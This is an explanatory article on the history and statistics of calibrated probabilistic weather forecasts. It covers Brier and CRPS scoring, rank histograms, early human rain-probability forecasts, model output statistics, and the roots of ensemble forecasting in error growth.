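# Why calibrated probabilistic weather forecasts lagged behind numerical prediction, and how statistics was brought in

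## What is a calibrated weather forecast, and how can calibration be checked?

A weather forecast can give a single value, such as a high of 21 degrees tomorrow, or a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain. Probability forecasts are calibrated, or "reliable" in meteorologists' terms, when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. Most forecasts of both kinds now begin with numerical weather prediction, in which a computer solves the equations of the atmosphere from an estimate of its present state. Weather services have run numerical forecasts since the mid-1950s, but they took far longer to get calibrated probabilities from them.

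### From observations to a numerical forecast

The Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes set out the procedure for numerical weather prediction in 1904, and its outline has not changed. Forecasters first estimate the state of the atmosphere at one moment from observations, then use the laws of physics to calculate how it will change. Lynch (2007), in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, recounts that Bjerknes listed seven quantities to follow (pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the three components of the wind) and seven equations to link them. The American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe had proposed a similar mathematical approach shortly before.

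Nobody can solve these equations exactly, so a computer usually approximates the solution. It divides the atmosphere into a grid, stores a value of each quantity at every grid point, and uses the equations to calculate how much each value changes over a short interval. It adds these changes to the current values to get the state slightly later, then repeats the step until it reaches the date being forecast.

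The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson calculated a weather forecast by hand and published the result in 1922. He calculated that the surface pressure at a point in central Europe would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, more than the difference between a deep storm and a strong high. The pressure there had hardly changed. Lynch later repeated the calculation on a computer and also got 145. When he adjusted the starting data so that the winds and pressures were in balance, the calculated change fell to less than 1 hectopascal. Richardson's method was therefore largely sound, and the error came from his starting data.

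In 1950 a Princeton group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first computer weather forecasts, on a machine called ENIAC. According to the online history *Before 1955*, the grid over North America had 270 points about 700 km apart, and each time step covered three hours. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. Routine computer forecasting began in Sweden in December 1954 and in the United States in May 1955. NOAA's *Our History*, the US weather service's own account, describes the 1955 results as very disappointing and of no use to forecasters, who did not get a useful model until 1958.

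### Ensembles and the probabilities drawn from them

Even a good estimate of the atmosphere's starting state contains errors, and small errors grow quickly. After some days they can ruin a forecast, and a single run of the model doesn't show when this is about to happen.

An ensemble is a set of numerical forecasts for the same period, and each forecast in the set is called a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run an ensemble operationally since December 1992 (Gneiting 2014, *Calibration of Medium-Range Weather Forecasts*). The members share one model, but ECMWF perturbs both the starting state and the model's physics, so their forecasts diverge (ECMWF, *Medium Range Ensemble*). The spread is how far apart the members are, which forecasters usually measure by their standard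 deviation.

The simplest way to get a probability from an ensemble is to count the members in which the event occurs. If 15 of 50 members have rain in London on Thursday, the chance of rain is 15/50, or 30%. The same method works for frost, or for wind above some limit.

The fraction 15/50 is a fair estimate of the probability only if the real weather behaves like one more draw from the process that produced the members. Much of the later history concerns this assumption. Gneiting describes it as an ideal, and nothing in the way people build an ensemble guarantees it. If the designers make the perturbations too small, all 50 members may agree on a dry Thursday, and the count gives a 0% chance of rain when rain is quite possible. Even a perfect ensemble needs some care, because 50 members are a small sample. Persson (2015), in *User guide to ECMWF forecast products*, warns forecasters against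 reading a unanimous ensemble as a flat 0% or 100%.

### Calibration and sharpness

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, give the plain definition: a method is calibrated if events with a stated probability p occur with relative frequency p. Persson's illustration uses thirty forecasts of 20%, after which the event should happen six times. (In a real sample of thirty, five or eight would be no scandal.)

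Calibration can't be judged from a single forecast. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain is consistent with either a wet or a dry day. Leutbecher notes in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems* that the atmosphere produces only one outcome each time, so the true distribution for that day remains unknown even afterwards. Checking calibration therefore requires collecting many forecasts, grouping those with similar probabilities, and comparing each group with the observed frequency. A reliability diagram plots these frequencies against the forecast probabilities, and for calibrated forecasts the points lie on the diagonal. A line flatter than the diagonal indicates overconfidence, because events given a low probability happen more often than forecast and events given a high probability happen less often. Persson reports that most forecasting systems, including human forecasters, are overconfident.

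Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, regardless of current conditions, will be perfectly calibrated in the long run. Forecasters call this a climatological forecast because it uses only the long-term average.

An example from Persson shows how little use a constant forecast is, even when it is calibrated. Two businesses each lose €100 if rain catches them unprepared. Protection costs the first €20 a day and the second €60. If the forecast is always 30%, the expected loss without protection is €30 a day, so the first should protect every day and the second never. They pay on average €20 and €30 a day, the same as they would with no forecast service. Suppose another forecaster, in a typical ten days, gives 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% once each, and 0% five times. These forecasts are also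 calibrated and add up to the same three wet days. But each business can now protect only when the probability is high enough to justify it, and their average daily costs fall to €10 and €24.

The second forecaster's probabilities are sharper. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. For a yes-or-no event, it is how close the probabilities come to 0% or 100%, and for a quantity such as temperature, it is how narrow the forecast distribution is. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the observations. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, combine the two into the aim that most of the field now accepts, "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". Calibration comes first because a sharp forecast can be poorly calibrated. A single forecast of 21 degrees,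 read as a certainty, is as sharp as a forecast can be, and for that reason is almost never calibrated.

### Scoring a probability: the Brier score

To compare forecasters it helps to have one number that takes in both properties. For yes-or-no events the most common choice is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

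Here $p_i$ is the probability in forecast $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if it rains and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not.

For the place with three wet days in ten, the constant 30% forecast scores 0.49 on each wet day and 0.09 on each dry one, an average of $0.3 \times 0.49 + 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.21$. The sharper forecaster averages 0.08. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 where such a gap comes from. If $n_k$ forecasts have the probability $p_k$, the event follows a fraction $\bar{o}_k$ of them, and its overall frequency is $\bar{o}$, then

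$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar{o}_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2 + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

The first term measures miscalibration and is zero for both forecasters in the example. The last term depends only on the climate and is 0.21 for both. Their scores differ only because of the middle term, resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Resolution is zero for the constant forecast and 0.13 for the sharper one.

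The climate term also makes a Brier score hard to interpret on its own. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, a constant forecast of 2% scores about 0.02, which is far better than 0.08 but requires no skill. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) caution in *Verification* that average scores may not be comparable unless they come from the same set of forecast situations.

### Why honesty pays under a proper score

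A forecaster who knows the scoring formula might try to get a better score by announcing a probability they don't believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 30% could announce 50% to look cautious, or 0% to look decisive. Whether this improves their score depends on the formula.

Write q for the probability the forecaster believes and p for the one he or she announces. With probability q it rains and the Brier score is $(1-p)^2$. Otherwise the score is $p^2$. The expected score is

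$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change $q(1-q)$, but can make $(p-q)^2$ zero by announcing their true belief, $p = q$. Any other announcement worsens the expected score by the square of its difference from $q$. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% has an expected score of 0.21 if they announce 30%, 0.25 if they announce 50%, and 0.30 if they announce 0%.

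The score loses this property if it uses the absolute difference instead of the squared difference. The expected score is then $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$. For a belief of 30%, this is 0.42 if the forecaster is honest and 0.30, a better score, if he or she announces 0%. The best tactic under this rule is to round every probability to 0% or 100%, so a weather service that used the rule to pick its methods would choose overconfident ones.

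Statisticians call a score proper if its expected value is best when forecasters state the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, credits the meteorologist Glenn Brier with showing in 1950 that forecasters cannot improve their expected squared score for yes-or-no events by misstating their beliefs. Sign conventions vary, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes: an influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery treats higher scores as better, while most later work treats lower ones as better. Lower scores are better in what follows.

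### Scoring a whole distribution: the CRPS

Rain or no rain is a yes-or-no matter, but temperature is not. An ensemble gives a whole distribution of possible temperatures, and the usual score for it is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability that the temperature will be x or lower, and let y be the temperature that occurs. Then

$$CRPS(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx$$

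where $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. This looks worse than it is. For any one threshold, say 20 degrees, the squared term is just the Brier score of the forecast that the temperature will not exceed 20. The CRPS adds these up over every possible threshold. It is also a proper score.

For an ensemble there is an equivalent form that suits hand calculation:

$$CRPS = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|$$

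The first part is the average distance from the M members to the observation. The second part is a credit that grows with the distance between members.

Suppose an ensemble's three members forecast 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and the observed temperature is 21. The members' distances from the observation are 3, 1 and 1, which average 1.67. The distances between members, counting each pair in both directions, add up to 16, which divided by 18 gives 0.89. The CRPS is the difference between these two values, 0.78 degrees. A single forecast of 20 degrees would score 1.00, because with only one member the CRPS is the absolute error. A weather centre can therefore compare an ensemble and an ordinary forecast on one scale.

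The same arithmetic shows how the score penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a second ensemble has members at 19.5, 20 and 20.5, with the same average as the first but a quarter of the spread. If the observation is 20, the narrow ensemble scores better, with 0.11 against 0.44. If it is 23, the wide ensemble scores better, with 2.11 against 2.78. Which one scores better over a season depends on how often large misses occur, and therefore on whether the narrow spread was justified.

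### The rank histogram

A score shows that one set of forecasts is worse than another, but not why. To find out, forecasters look at where the observations fall among the ensemble members.

A training lesson from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, shows how to build a rank histogram, or Talagrand diagram, from a ten-member temperature forecast. Sorted from coldest to warmest, the members in the example run from 40 to 54 degrees Fahrenheit. Their ten values mark off eleven bins, with one below the coldest member, one above the warmest and nine in between. Each day's forecast sets new bin edges, and the histogram plots how many observations landed in each of the eleven bins over a month or a season.

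If an ensemble of M members is calibrated, the observation is like one more member, so each of the M + 1 values is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. The observation therefore falls below the whole ensemble with probability 1/(M + 1), and above it with the same probability. It should lie outside the ensemble's range in 2/(M + 1) of cases, which is half the time for three members and 2/51, or about 4%, for 50 members. An ensemble whose range always contained the observation would be too wide.

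The same reasoning applies to every bin, so the histogram of a calibrated ensemble is flat apart from chance variation. A U shape, with too many observations in the end bins, suggests that the ensemble is underdispersed, meaning that its spread is too small for its errors and its probabilities are overconfident. A hump in the middle suggests too much spread. A slope suggests bias, a systematic error in one direction. If the forecasts run too warm, for instance, the observations pile up in the cold bins. Bias and too little spread often occur together, and Persson notes that the U may then become a J.

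These readings are only suggestions. Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat histogram and that a U shape can have causes other than a lack of spread, such as errors in the observations. In Persson's example, 50 members span only 5 degrees, so the average bin is 0.1 degrees wide. This is narrower than the uncertainty of the measurement, so the bin the observation lands in depends partly on chance. The bins are wider towards the edges, which makes the observation more likely to land in the outer ones by chance. Marzban, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, add that the similarity of weather on neighbouring days can by itself give an unbiased ensemble's histogram a convincing slope.

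Gneiting and his co-authors developed the objection furthest in their 2007 paper. They simulated 10,000 forecasts by each of four imaginary forecasters and drew, for each forecaster, the equivalent of a rank histogram for continuous distributions. All four histograms were essentially flat, although only one forecaster knew the true distribution every time. Another knew only the climate and issued the same broad distribution every time. A third mixed the true distribution with a shifted copy of itself. The last, borrowed from Hamill, chose at random among three faulty forecasts, one too high, one too low and one too wide.

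The histogram is still useful, since a strong U shape is good evidence of miscalibration, but flatness is necessary rather than sufficient for a good forecast. A proper score can distinguish between forecasters whose histograms are equally flat. For a calibrated normal distribution, the average CRPS is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{\pi}$. In the simulation, the true distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and the climatological one has $\sqrt{2}$, so the first two forecasters would average 0.56 and 0.80 respectively.

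A rougher check, which needs no histogram, compares the typical error of the ensemble mean with the spread. In a calibrated ensemble the two should match. More exactly, Leutbecher shows that if the members and the real weather come from the same distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the mean of M members is $(1 + 1/M)\sigma^2$. With 50 members the correction is only 2%. If the errors are persistently much larger than the spread, the ensemble is overconfident or biased.

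### Better physics, unreliable probabilities

Numerical forecasting has been a great success by the usual measures. Lynch puts the gain at about one day per decade, and American 72-hour forecasts became as accurate as 36-hour forecasts had been about 15 years earlier. The record of probabilistic forecasts is weaker. Leutbecher cites a comparison of the Canadian, American and ECMWF ensembles in May and June 2002, ten years after ensembles became operational. None of the three had a spread that matched the error throughout the ten-day range. The spread was too large in the first days and too small later. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, still find that statistical correction significantly improves ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of wind speed.

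The difficulty of detecting poor calibration cannot fully explain why calibrated forecasts lagged. In 1950, the year of the ENIAC computer forecasts, Brier published a sound way to score probability forecasts. Gneiting observes that meteorologists traditionally treated forecasting as a deterministic problem with one right answer, and the statistician Adrian Raftery has argued that numerical forecasting made little effective use of statistics until recently. Both remarks are somewhat surprising, because Brier was a meteorologist and devised his score to check probability forecasts that people were already making without computers.

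## Were reliable weather probabilities available before ensembles?

Reliable probabilities of rain were available before ensembles. Forecasters in the United States issued them from their own judgment, nationwide from 1965, and they matched the observed frequencies well. From the late 1960s, the US weather service also calculated probabilities by regression on the output of a numerical model. Both practices were routine at least two decades before the first operational ensembles in 1992.

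### From confidence grades to percentages

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer of Western Australia, proposed that every weather prediction should carry a number showing how confident the forecaster was in it. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) opens its review of forecasters' calibration with his proposal. Meteorologists long regarded Cooke's articles as the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasts, although Murphy (1998), in *The Early History of Probability Forecasts*, found that others had made parts of the argument before Cooke. A confidence grade shows which forecasts are safer, but it isn't a probability. We can check whether forecasts with high grades come true more often than those with low grades, but not whether the grades are calibrated.

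In 1920, the Weather Bureau office at Roswell, New Mexico, issued numerical probabilities of rain for the Pecos Valley, and Cleve Hallenbeck described the forecasts that year. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, thinks Hallenbeck's account may be the first of probability forecasts in the modern sense, with a number attached to a clearly defined event. In 1922, the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström worked out when it pays to protect a business against bad weather, much as in the example of the two businesses above, but he did this for yes-or-no forecasts. The American J. C. Thompson did not make the practical case for numerical probabilities until around 1950.

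*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) appeared in January of that year and cites both Cooke and Hallenbeck. Brier had been scoring experimental rain forecasts that a section of the Weather Bureau made for six-hour periods, and had done so for several months. He also compared 85 probability forecasts with what happened. Rain became more frequent as the forecast probability rose, but even when the forecaster gave 80% to 100%, it rained no more than half the time. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale. He attributed some of the early criticism of the score to forecasters' disillusionment at discovering how seldom they could predict rain with any confidence.

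Forecasters at Salt Lake City attached confidence factors to their forecasts in the winter of 1949–50, with good results. The Travelers Weather Service, a private company, began issuing rain probabilities at Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955, and the Weather Bureau did the same in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957. After four winters in San Francisco, the forecaster Halbert Root concluded that experienced staff could give economically useful probabilities up to two days ahead.

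### How good were the forecasters?

The Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office ran one of the best-documented trials, from February 1963 to January 1965. Four times a day, the forecaster on duty wrote down a probability of measurable rain or snow at the city's airport for each of the coming 12-hour periods. Stallard, in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, gives the full counts. (The halves arise because he split forecasts of 15% and 25% equally between the neighbouring classes.)

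| Forecast probability | Forecasts, 12–24 hours ahead | Precipitation followed | Forecasts, 24–36 hours ahead | Precipitation followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 781 | 3% | 680 | 5% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 10% | 303.5 | 11% |
| 20% | 157 | 19% | 196.5 | 25% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 33% | 70 | 34% |
| 40% | 49 | 37% | 55 | 44% |
| 50% | 23 | 52% | 24 | 54% |
| 60% | 61 | 61% | 70 | 50% |
| 70% | 32 | 69% | 29 | 69% |
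| 80% | 35 | 80% | 19 | 84% |
| 90% | 41 | 83% | 15 | 80% |
| Over 90% | 18 | 89% | none | – |

For forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead, the observed frequency was within three percentage points of the stated probability in every class up to 80%. In the 90% class it was seven points too low, but with 41 forecasts that difference could easily be chance.

The forecasters also gave high probabilities less often as the range grew. They gave 70% or more in 126 of 1,462 forecasts for the nearer period in the table, 63 of 1,462 for the later one, and only 13 of 731 for 36 to 48 hours ahead. Their probabilities moved towards the long-term average because they could no longer tell wet days from dry ones as well. Their improvement in Brier score over a constant climatological forecast fell accordingly, from 41% to 33% and then to 5%. Calibration was slightly worse at the longest range, where it rained after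 only 5 of the 16 forecasts of 50%, but most of the loss of skill was in resolution.

In 1965 the Weather Bureau began issuing rain probabilities nationwide. Glahn, in *Statistics in Hydrometeorological Forecasting*, attributes this largely to the perseverance of Charles Roberts, who headed the Bureau's Technical Procedures Branch. The forecasts gave, and still give, the probability that at least 0.01 inch (about a quarter of a millimetre) of precipitation will fall at a given point during the stated period, usually 12 hours. Snow is measured by the depth of water it melts to.

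The words "at a given point" matter more than they may seem to. In 1966 the meteorologist Edward Epstein compared the chance of rain at a point, $P_p$, with the chance of rain somewhere in a surrounding area, $P_a$. He assumed circular patches of rain scattered at random, each Q times as large as the forecast area, which is also a circle. In this model

$$1 - P_a = (1 - P_p)^{(1 + 1/\sqrt{Q})^2}$$

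Suppose the chance of rain at any one point is 10%. If each patch of rain is 100 times as large as the forecast area, as in a broad winter storm, the exponent is 1.21 and the chance of rain somewhere in the area is 12%. If the patches are summer showers a quarter the size of the area, the exponent is 9 and the chance is 61%. A forecaster who gave the chance of rain somewhere in the area would therefore appear badly miscalibrated when checked against a single rain gauge.

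Many forecasters did have another definition in mind. Allan Murphy and the decision theorist Robert Winkler surveyed 689 of the service's forecasters in 1972. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports that only 40.1% preferred the official definition, while 35.6% preferred the probability of rain somewhere in the area and 14.5% the fraction of the area that would get wet. Some forecasters also announced probabilities that differed from what they believed. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports that about half were influenced by how they thought the public read the numbers. Some of these moved their forecasts towards a plain yes or no and others towards the climatological average, both of which worsen the expected Brier score.

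Given so much confusion, poor calibration would not have been surprising, and Epstein did not expect the probabilities to be well calibrated. According to Wilks, he wrote in 1966 that he gave a stated probability about as much weight as ten past cases. On that view, the true frequency behind a 50% forecast might well be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

The results were much better than that. A Weather Bureau report of March 1969 tabulated the 1967–68 forecasts for the nation and each region. Glahn describes them as quite reliable, except that rain followed the highest probabilities less often than it should have. The Philadelphia figures hint at the same fault. Diagrams that Murphy published in 1985 show high reliability by 1980–81. They use about 12,000 forecasts made across the country in half a year, and Wilks calculates that, with so many, the frequency for each stated probability was uncertain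 by only about 2.5 percentage points. By comparison, Epstein's 1966 assumption implied an uncertainty of 15 points for a 50% forecast.

Forecasters already had computed probabilities to consult when the later data were collected, so those data reflect more than human judgment. The Philadelphia trial and the 1967–68 tables are better evidence of human judgment because they date from before the service had any such guidance for rain.

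### Why forecasters were an exception

Most people who state probabilities are overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity. The true value fell outside the range 20% to 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Weather forecasters were the exception, and the reviewers called them "quite well calibrated". The reviewers suggested daily practice as the likely reason but did not settle whether the cause was training, experience or the kind of quantity that forecasters deal with.

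Practice seems the best explanation, because forecasters were not calibrated at everything. The forecaster in Brier's table was far too confident. An experiment at the St. Louis forecast office in the winter of 1972–73 gives a closer comparison, because the same people made two kinds of forecast for the same weather. Fourteen forecasters prepared 771 sets of forecasts, each with probabilities of rain at particular gauges and a probability of rain at one or more of 20 gauges in the area. Winkler and Murphy report that the point probabilities, a kind the forecasters issued every working day, were quite reliable, but the area probabilities were much too low. In 59 cases a forecaster gave the area a smaller chance of rain than one of the points inside it, which is impossible because rain at that point counts as rain in the area.

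Probability forecasts of temperature were also new. In Denver, two forecasters gave ranges that they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the day's high or low. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the observed temperature 45% of the time and the 75% ranges 73% of the time. Two of their colleagues instead gave probabilities for ranges of fixed width. They gave ranges of 5 degrees Fahrenheit an average probability of 60%, but the temperature fell inside only 46% of the time. For ranges of 9 degrees, the figures were 80% and 66%. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, conclude that such forecasts are feasible, which is a fair conclusion for the first pair. Because only two people used each method, the experiment can't show whether the difference in results came from the methods or the forecasters.

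The evidence that human forecasters were well calibrated is very strong for rain but thin for other weather. By the early 1980s, the statistician Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* could treat probability forecasting as an established practice among meteorologists. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes the field as unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail.

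### Turning a regression into a probability

Forecasters have to think about each place and period individually, so their judgment doesn't scale well, but regression does. In the late 1950s, Robert Miller of the Travelers Research Center in Hartford applied regression to yes-or-no weather events. He coded each past case as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, then fitted a regression equation to these values as if they were ordinary measurements.

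This works because the average of a set of zeros and ones is the fraction that are ones, so a line fitted through them estimates how often the event happens at each value of the predictor. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the line with the smallest mean squared difference between the fitted values and the outcomes. For zeros and ones, that quantity is the Brier score, so least squares finds the straight-line forecast with the best Brier score on the past data.

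Here is a small invented example. Out of 30 past days, ten had a humidity of 50%, and it rained on one of them. Ten had 70%, with three wet days, and ten had 90%, with eight. The average humidity is 70% and it rained on 12 days in 30, or 40%. If h is the humidity in percent, the least-squares line is

$$p = 0.40 + 0.0175\,(h - 70)$$

This gives sensible values in the middle of the range, but at a humidity of 40% it gives a probability of −12.5%. Forecasters usually set any value below 0% to 0% and any value above 100% to 100%, which was crude but workable.

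Logistic regression avoids the problem by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, instead of to the probability itself. Converted back to a probability, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that never leaves the interval between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bh)}}$$

For the same 30 days, the best-fitting values are about a = −7.17 and b = 0.0935.

| Humidity | Observed frequency | Straight line | Logistic curve |
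|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | no cases | −12.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| 70% | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| 90% | 80% | 75% | 78% |
| 100% | no cases | 92.5% | 90% |

Meteorologists had the logistic form by 1967, but fitting it to large data sets took a lot of computing by the standards of the time. No formula gives a and b directly, except in a very restricted case, so the computer has to improve a first guess step by step. The straight line remained the most widely used form.

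### Perfect prog and model output statistics

Miller's group mostly used past observations as predictors. This works for forecasts an hour or so ahead, but for tomorrow's weather it ignores what a numerical model can calculate. The models of the 1960s gave useful forecasts of the upper air but not of local weather near the ground, such as the high temperature in a particular city. Regression could estimate that local weather from the models' upper-air forecasts, and the Weather Bureau tried two ways of doing this.

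William Klein and his colleagues developed the first, which meteorologists call "perfect prog" ("prog" is short for prognosis). They fitted a regression from past observations of the upper air to the temperatures observed at each city. To make a forecast, they put the numerical model's prediction of the upper air into the equation in place of the observations. The method is called "perfect" because it treats the model's forecast as if it were perfect.

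The second method is model output statistics, or MOS, which Glahn and his colleague Dale Lowry developed at the Weather Bureau. Developers fit a regression equation of the same form to an archive of the model's past forecasts, each paired with the weather that followed. The equation therefore relates the weather to what the model predicted rather than to the actual state of the upper air.

The difference sounds slight, but it matters a good deal for probabilities. Suppose that the humidity averages 60%, that it rains on 30% of days, and that each extra point of observed humidity raises the chance of rain by 1.5 percentage points. The perfect-prog equation is then

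$$p = 0.30 + 0.015\,(h - 60)$$

Now suppose the model is biased and its humidity forecasts average 65%. Today it forecasts 85%. Perfect prog gives a 67.5% chance of rain, partly because the equation counts those five surplus points as real moisture. It would also give 67.5% whether the forecast was for tomorrow or for ten days ahead, when the model might have no skill.

For MOS, write f for the forecast humidity and r for the correlation between forecast and observed humidity at the range in question. If the forecasts vary as much as the observations do, and carry information about rain only through the humidity, the regression gives

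$$p = 0.30 + 0.015\,r\,(f - 65)$$

The 65 removes the bias, because a forecast now counts as moist only if it is moister than the model's usual forecast. The factor r accounts for fading skill and doesn't have to be set by hand, because the archive includes the days when the model predicted moist air but no rain fell, and these flatten the fitted line. With r at 0.9, a forecast of 85% humidity gives a 57% chance of rain. With r at 0.5 it gives 45%, and with r at 0 it gives 30%, which is the climatological frequency. The forecasters at Philadelphia had made the same kind of adjustment by judgment.

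Glahn recalls that perfect prog had this problem. Its rain probabilities varied about as much at long range as at short range, instead of moving towards the climatological frequencies, so they were overconfident. However, perfect prog needs no archive of the model's forecasts, and some services kept it for cases where they had too few.

MOS reached forecasters a few months before perfect prog. The Weather Bureau issued its first operational MOS product on June 10, 1968, using a simple model that covered the eastern United States. Perfect-prog temperature forecasts began on an experimental basis that September, and in March 1970 an improved version replaced the forecasts that staff had made by judgment. Computed rain probabilities for the eastern states began in 1969. On January 1, 1972, MOS rain probabilities for the contiguous United States replaced a product that National Meteorological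 Center staff had prepared by hand. Many other countries later adopted MOS.

These dates don't fit well with Raftery's statement that numerical forecasting was slow to make effective use of statistics. The US weather service was using statistics to correct a numerical model and get probabilities from it for the entire country twenty years before it had an ensemble. His statement better describes the numerical models themselves, where statistics had a smaller role.

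### How well MOS worked, and what it left out

An early comparison between MOS and forecasters gave a mixed result. In the winter of 1972–73, Murphy and Winkler had nine forecasters at Great Falls, Montana, and six at Seattle write down a probability of rain, look at the MOS probability, and then write down a final one. At Great Falls the MOS probabilities were better calibrated than the forecasters' and scored slightly better. At Seattle the forecasters did better on both measures, and their probabilities averaged 35%, compared with 43% for MOS. The forecasters changed their probabilities very little after seeing the MOS ones. Many of the individual probabilities were based on few cases, so the comparison was not decisive. Glahn says that published work from 1972 onwards repeatedly showed the centrally produced probabilities to be reliable and skilful. He is not a neutral source, because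 he helped develop MOS, but nothing about the method makes his claim surprising.

MOS had a limitation that better data could not remove. It used a single run of the model, so the uncertainty in its forecasts reflected the average error of similar forecasts in the past. That uncertainty changed from day to day only if the predictors changed. A forecast humidity of 70% gave a moderate chance of rain and one of 95% a high chance, but two days with identical predictors got identical probabilities, even if the atmosphere was in a stable pattern on one day and sensitive to small disturbances on the other.

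If MOS forecasts a low of 5 degrees Celsius and its past errors have had a standard deviation of 3.2 degrees, the chance of frost is about 6%, assuming normally distributed errors. But suppose half of such nights are settled and half are unsettled, and the standard deviation is 2 degrees on settled nights and 4 degrees on unsettled nights. (The overall standard deviation is still about 3.2 degrees, because the squares of the two are averaged.) The chance of frost is then 0.6% on a settled night and 10.6% on an unsettled one.

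A forecast of 6% for every such night is calibrated, but a fruit grower for whom protection is worth the cost only when the risk exceeds 8% would never protect the crop, even on unsettled nights when the risk is above that threshold. The developers could add a predictor for unsettled weather only if the single run contained some sign of it. MOS could therefore be reliable but have less resolution than was possible.

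The laboratory that produced MOS extended its probabilities to other kinds of weather, including the height of the cloud base, visibility, and the chance that any precipitation would be frozen. It sent these to local offices by teletypewriter and facsimile, along with categorical forecasts made by applying thresholds to the probabilities. A categorical forecast might give the range in which visibility would fall. Local forecasters were the main users, but they rarely used the probabilities. Glahn reports that the service largely discontinued them "for lack of pull from the user community", even though they were reliable. The probability of rain stayed in the public forecast.

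## Why did ensemble forecasting take from the 1950s to 1992 to become routine?

An ensemble can distinguish a settled night from an unsettled one when a single run may not. By 1951 meteorologists had the argument for running several forecasts, and by 1974 they had a workable method. But no weather centre routinely ran an ensemble for the medium range (about three days to two weeks ahead) until the end of 1992.

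### How errors grow

The British meteorologist Eric Eady objected to single forecasts in 1951, soon after the ENIAC group had produced the first ones by computer. Lorenz (2005) quotes his argument in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*. Eady wrote that observations never give the starting state exactly, and that small errors in that state can grow exponentially because the atmosphere is normally unstable. Many futures are therefore consistent with the same observations, and a single computation "will simply pick out, arbitrarily, one member of the set". Lewis (2005), in *Roots of ensemble forecasting*, considers Eady the first meteorologist to raise this concern.

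A few years later the American Philip Thompson noticed that computer forecasts were worse when reports from one weather ship in the Pacific failed to arrive (Tribbia 2017, *Historical Review*). In 1957 he estimated how fast errors in the starting state grow, and concluded that after about a week a forecast would be no better than a random guess. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made a more elaborate estimate in 1969 and got about two weeks. Both figures appear in *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (Barkmeijer, Buizza and colleagues 2013), a collection of recollections by people who helped build the European ensemble.

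Lorenz showed in 1963 that three simple equations with no random element can be unpredictable in practice. Two solutions that start almost identically drift apart until they no longer resemble each other. When errors grow exponentially, better observations have limited benefit. If errors double every two days, a starting error of half a degree becomes 8 degrees after eight days, and halving the starting error delays this by only two days.

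Errors also grow at different speeds on different days. A very simple nonlinear equation shows why:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x^2$$

If x stands for the weather and a forecast starts with a small error $\delta$, the error changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -2x\,\delta$$

The error shrinks when $x$ is positive and grows when $x$ is negative. In a linear equation such as $dx/dt = ax$, the error would grow at the same rate $a$ everywhere. The equations of the atmosphere are nonlinear, so the two-week limit is only an average. Lorenz gives an example from a three-variable model of the atmosphere, in which errors generally grow more slowly than in reality. From one starting state, errors doubled about every four days for some weeks, then stopped growing for two months. A forecaster can't tell from a single run which of these periods is coming.

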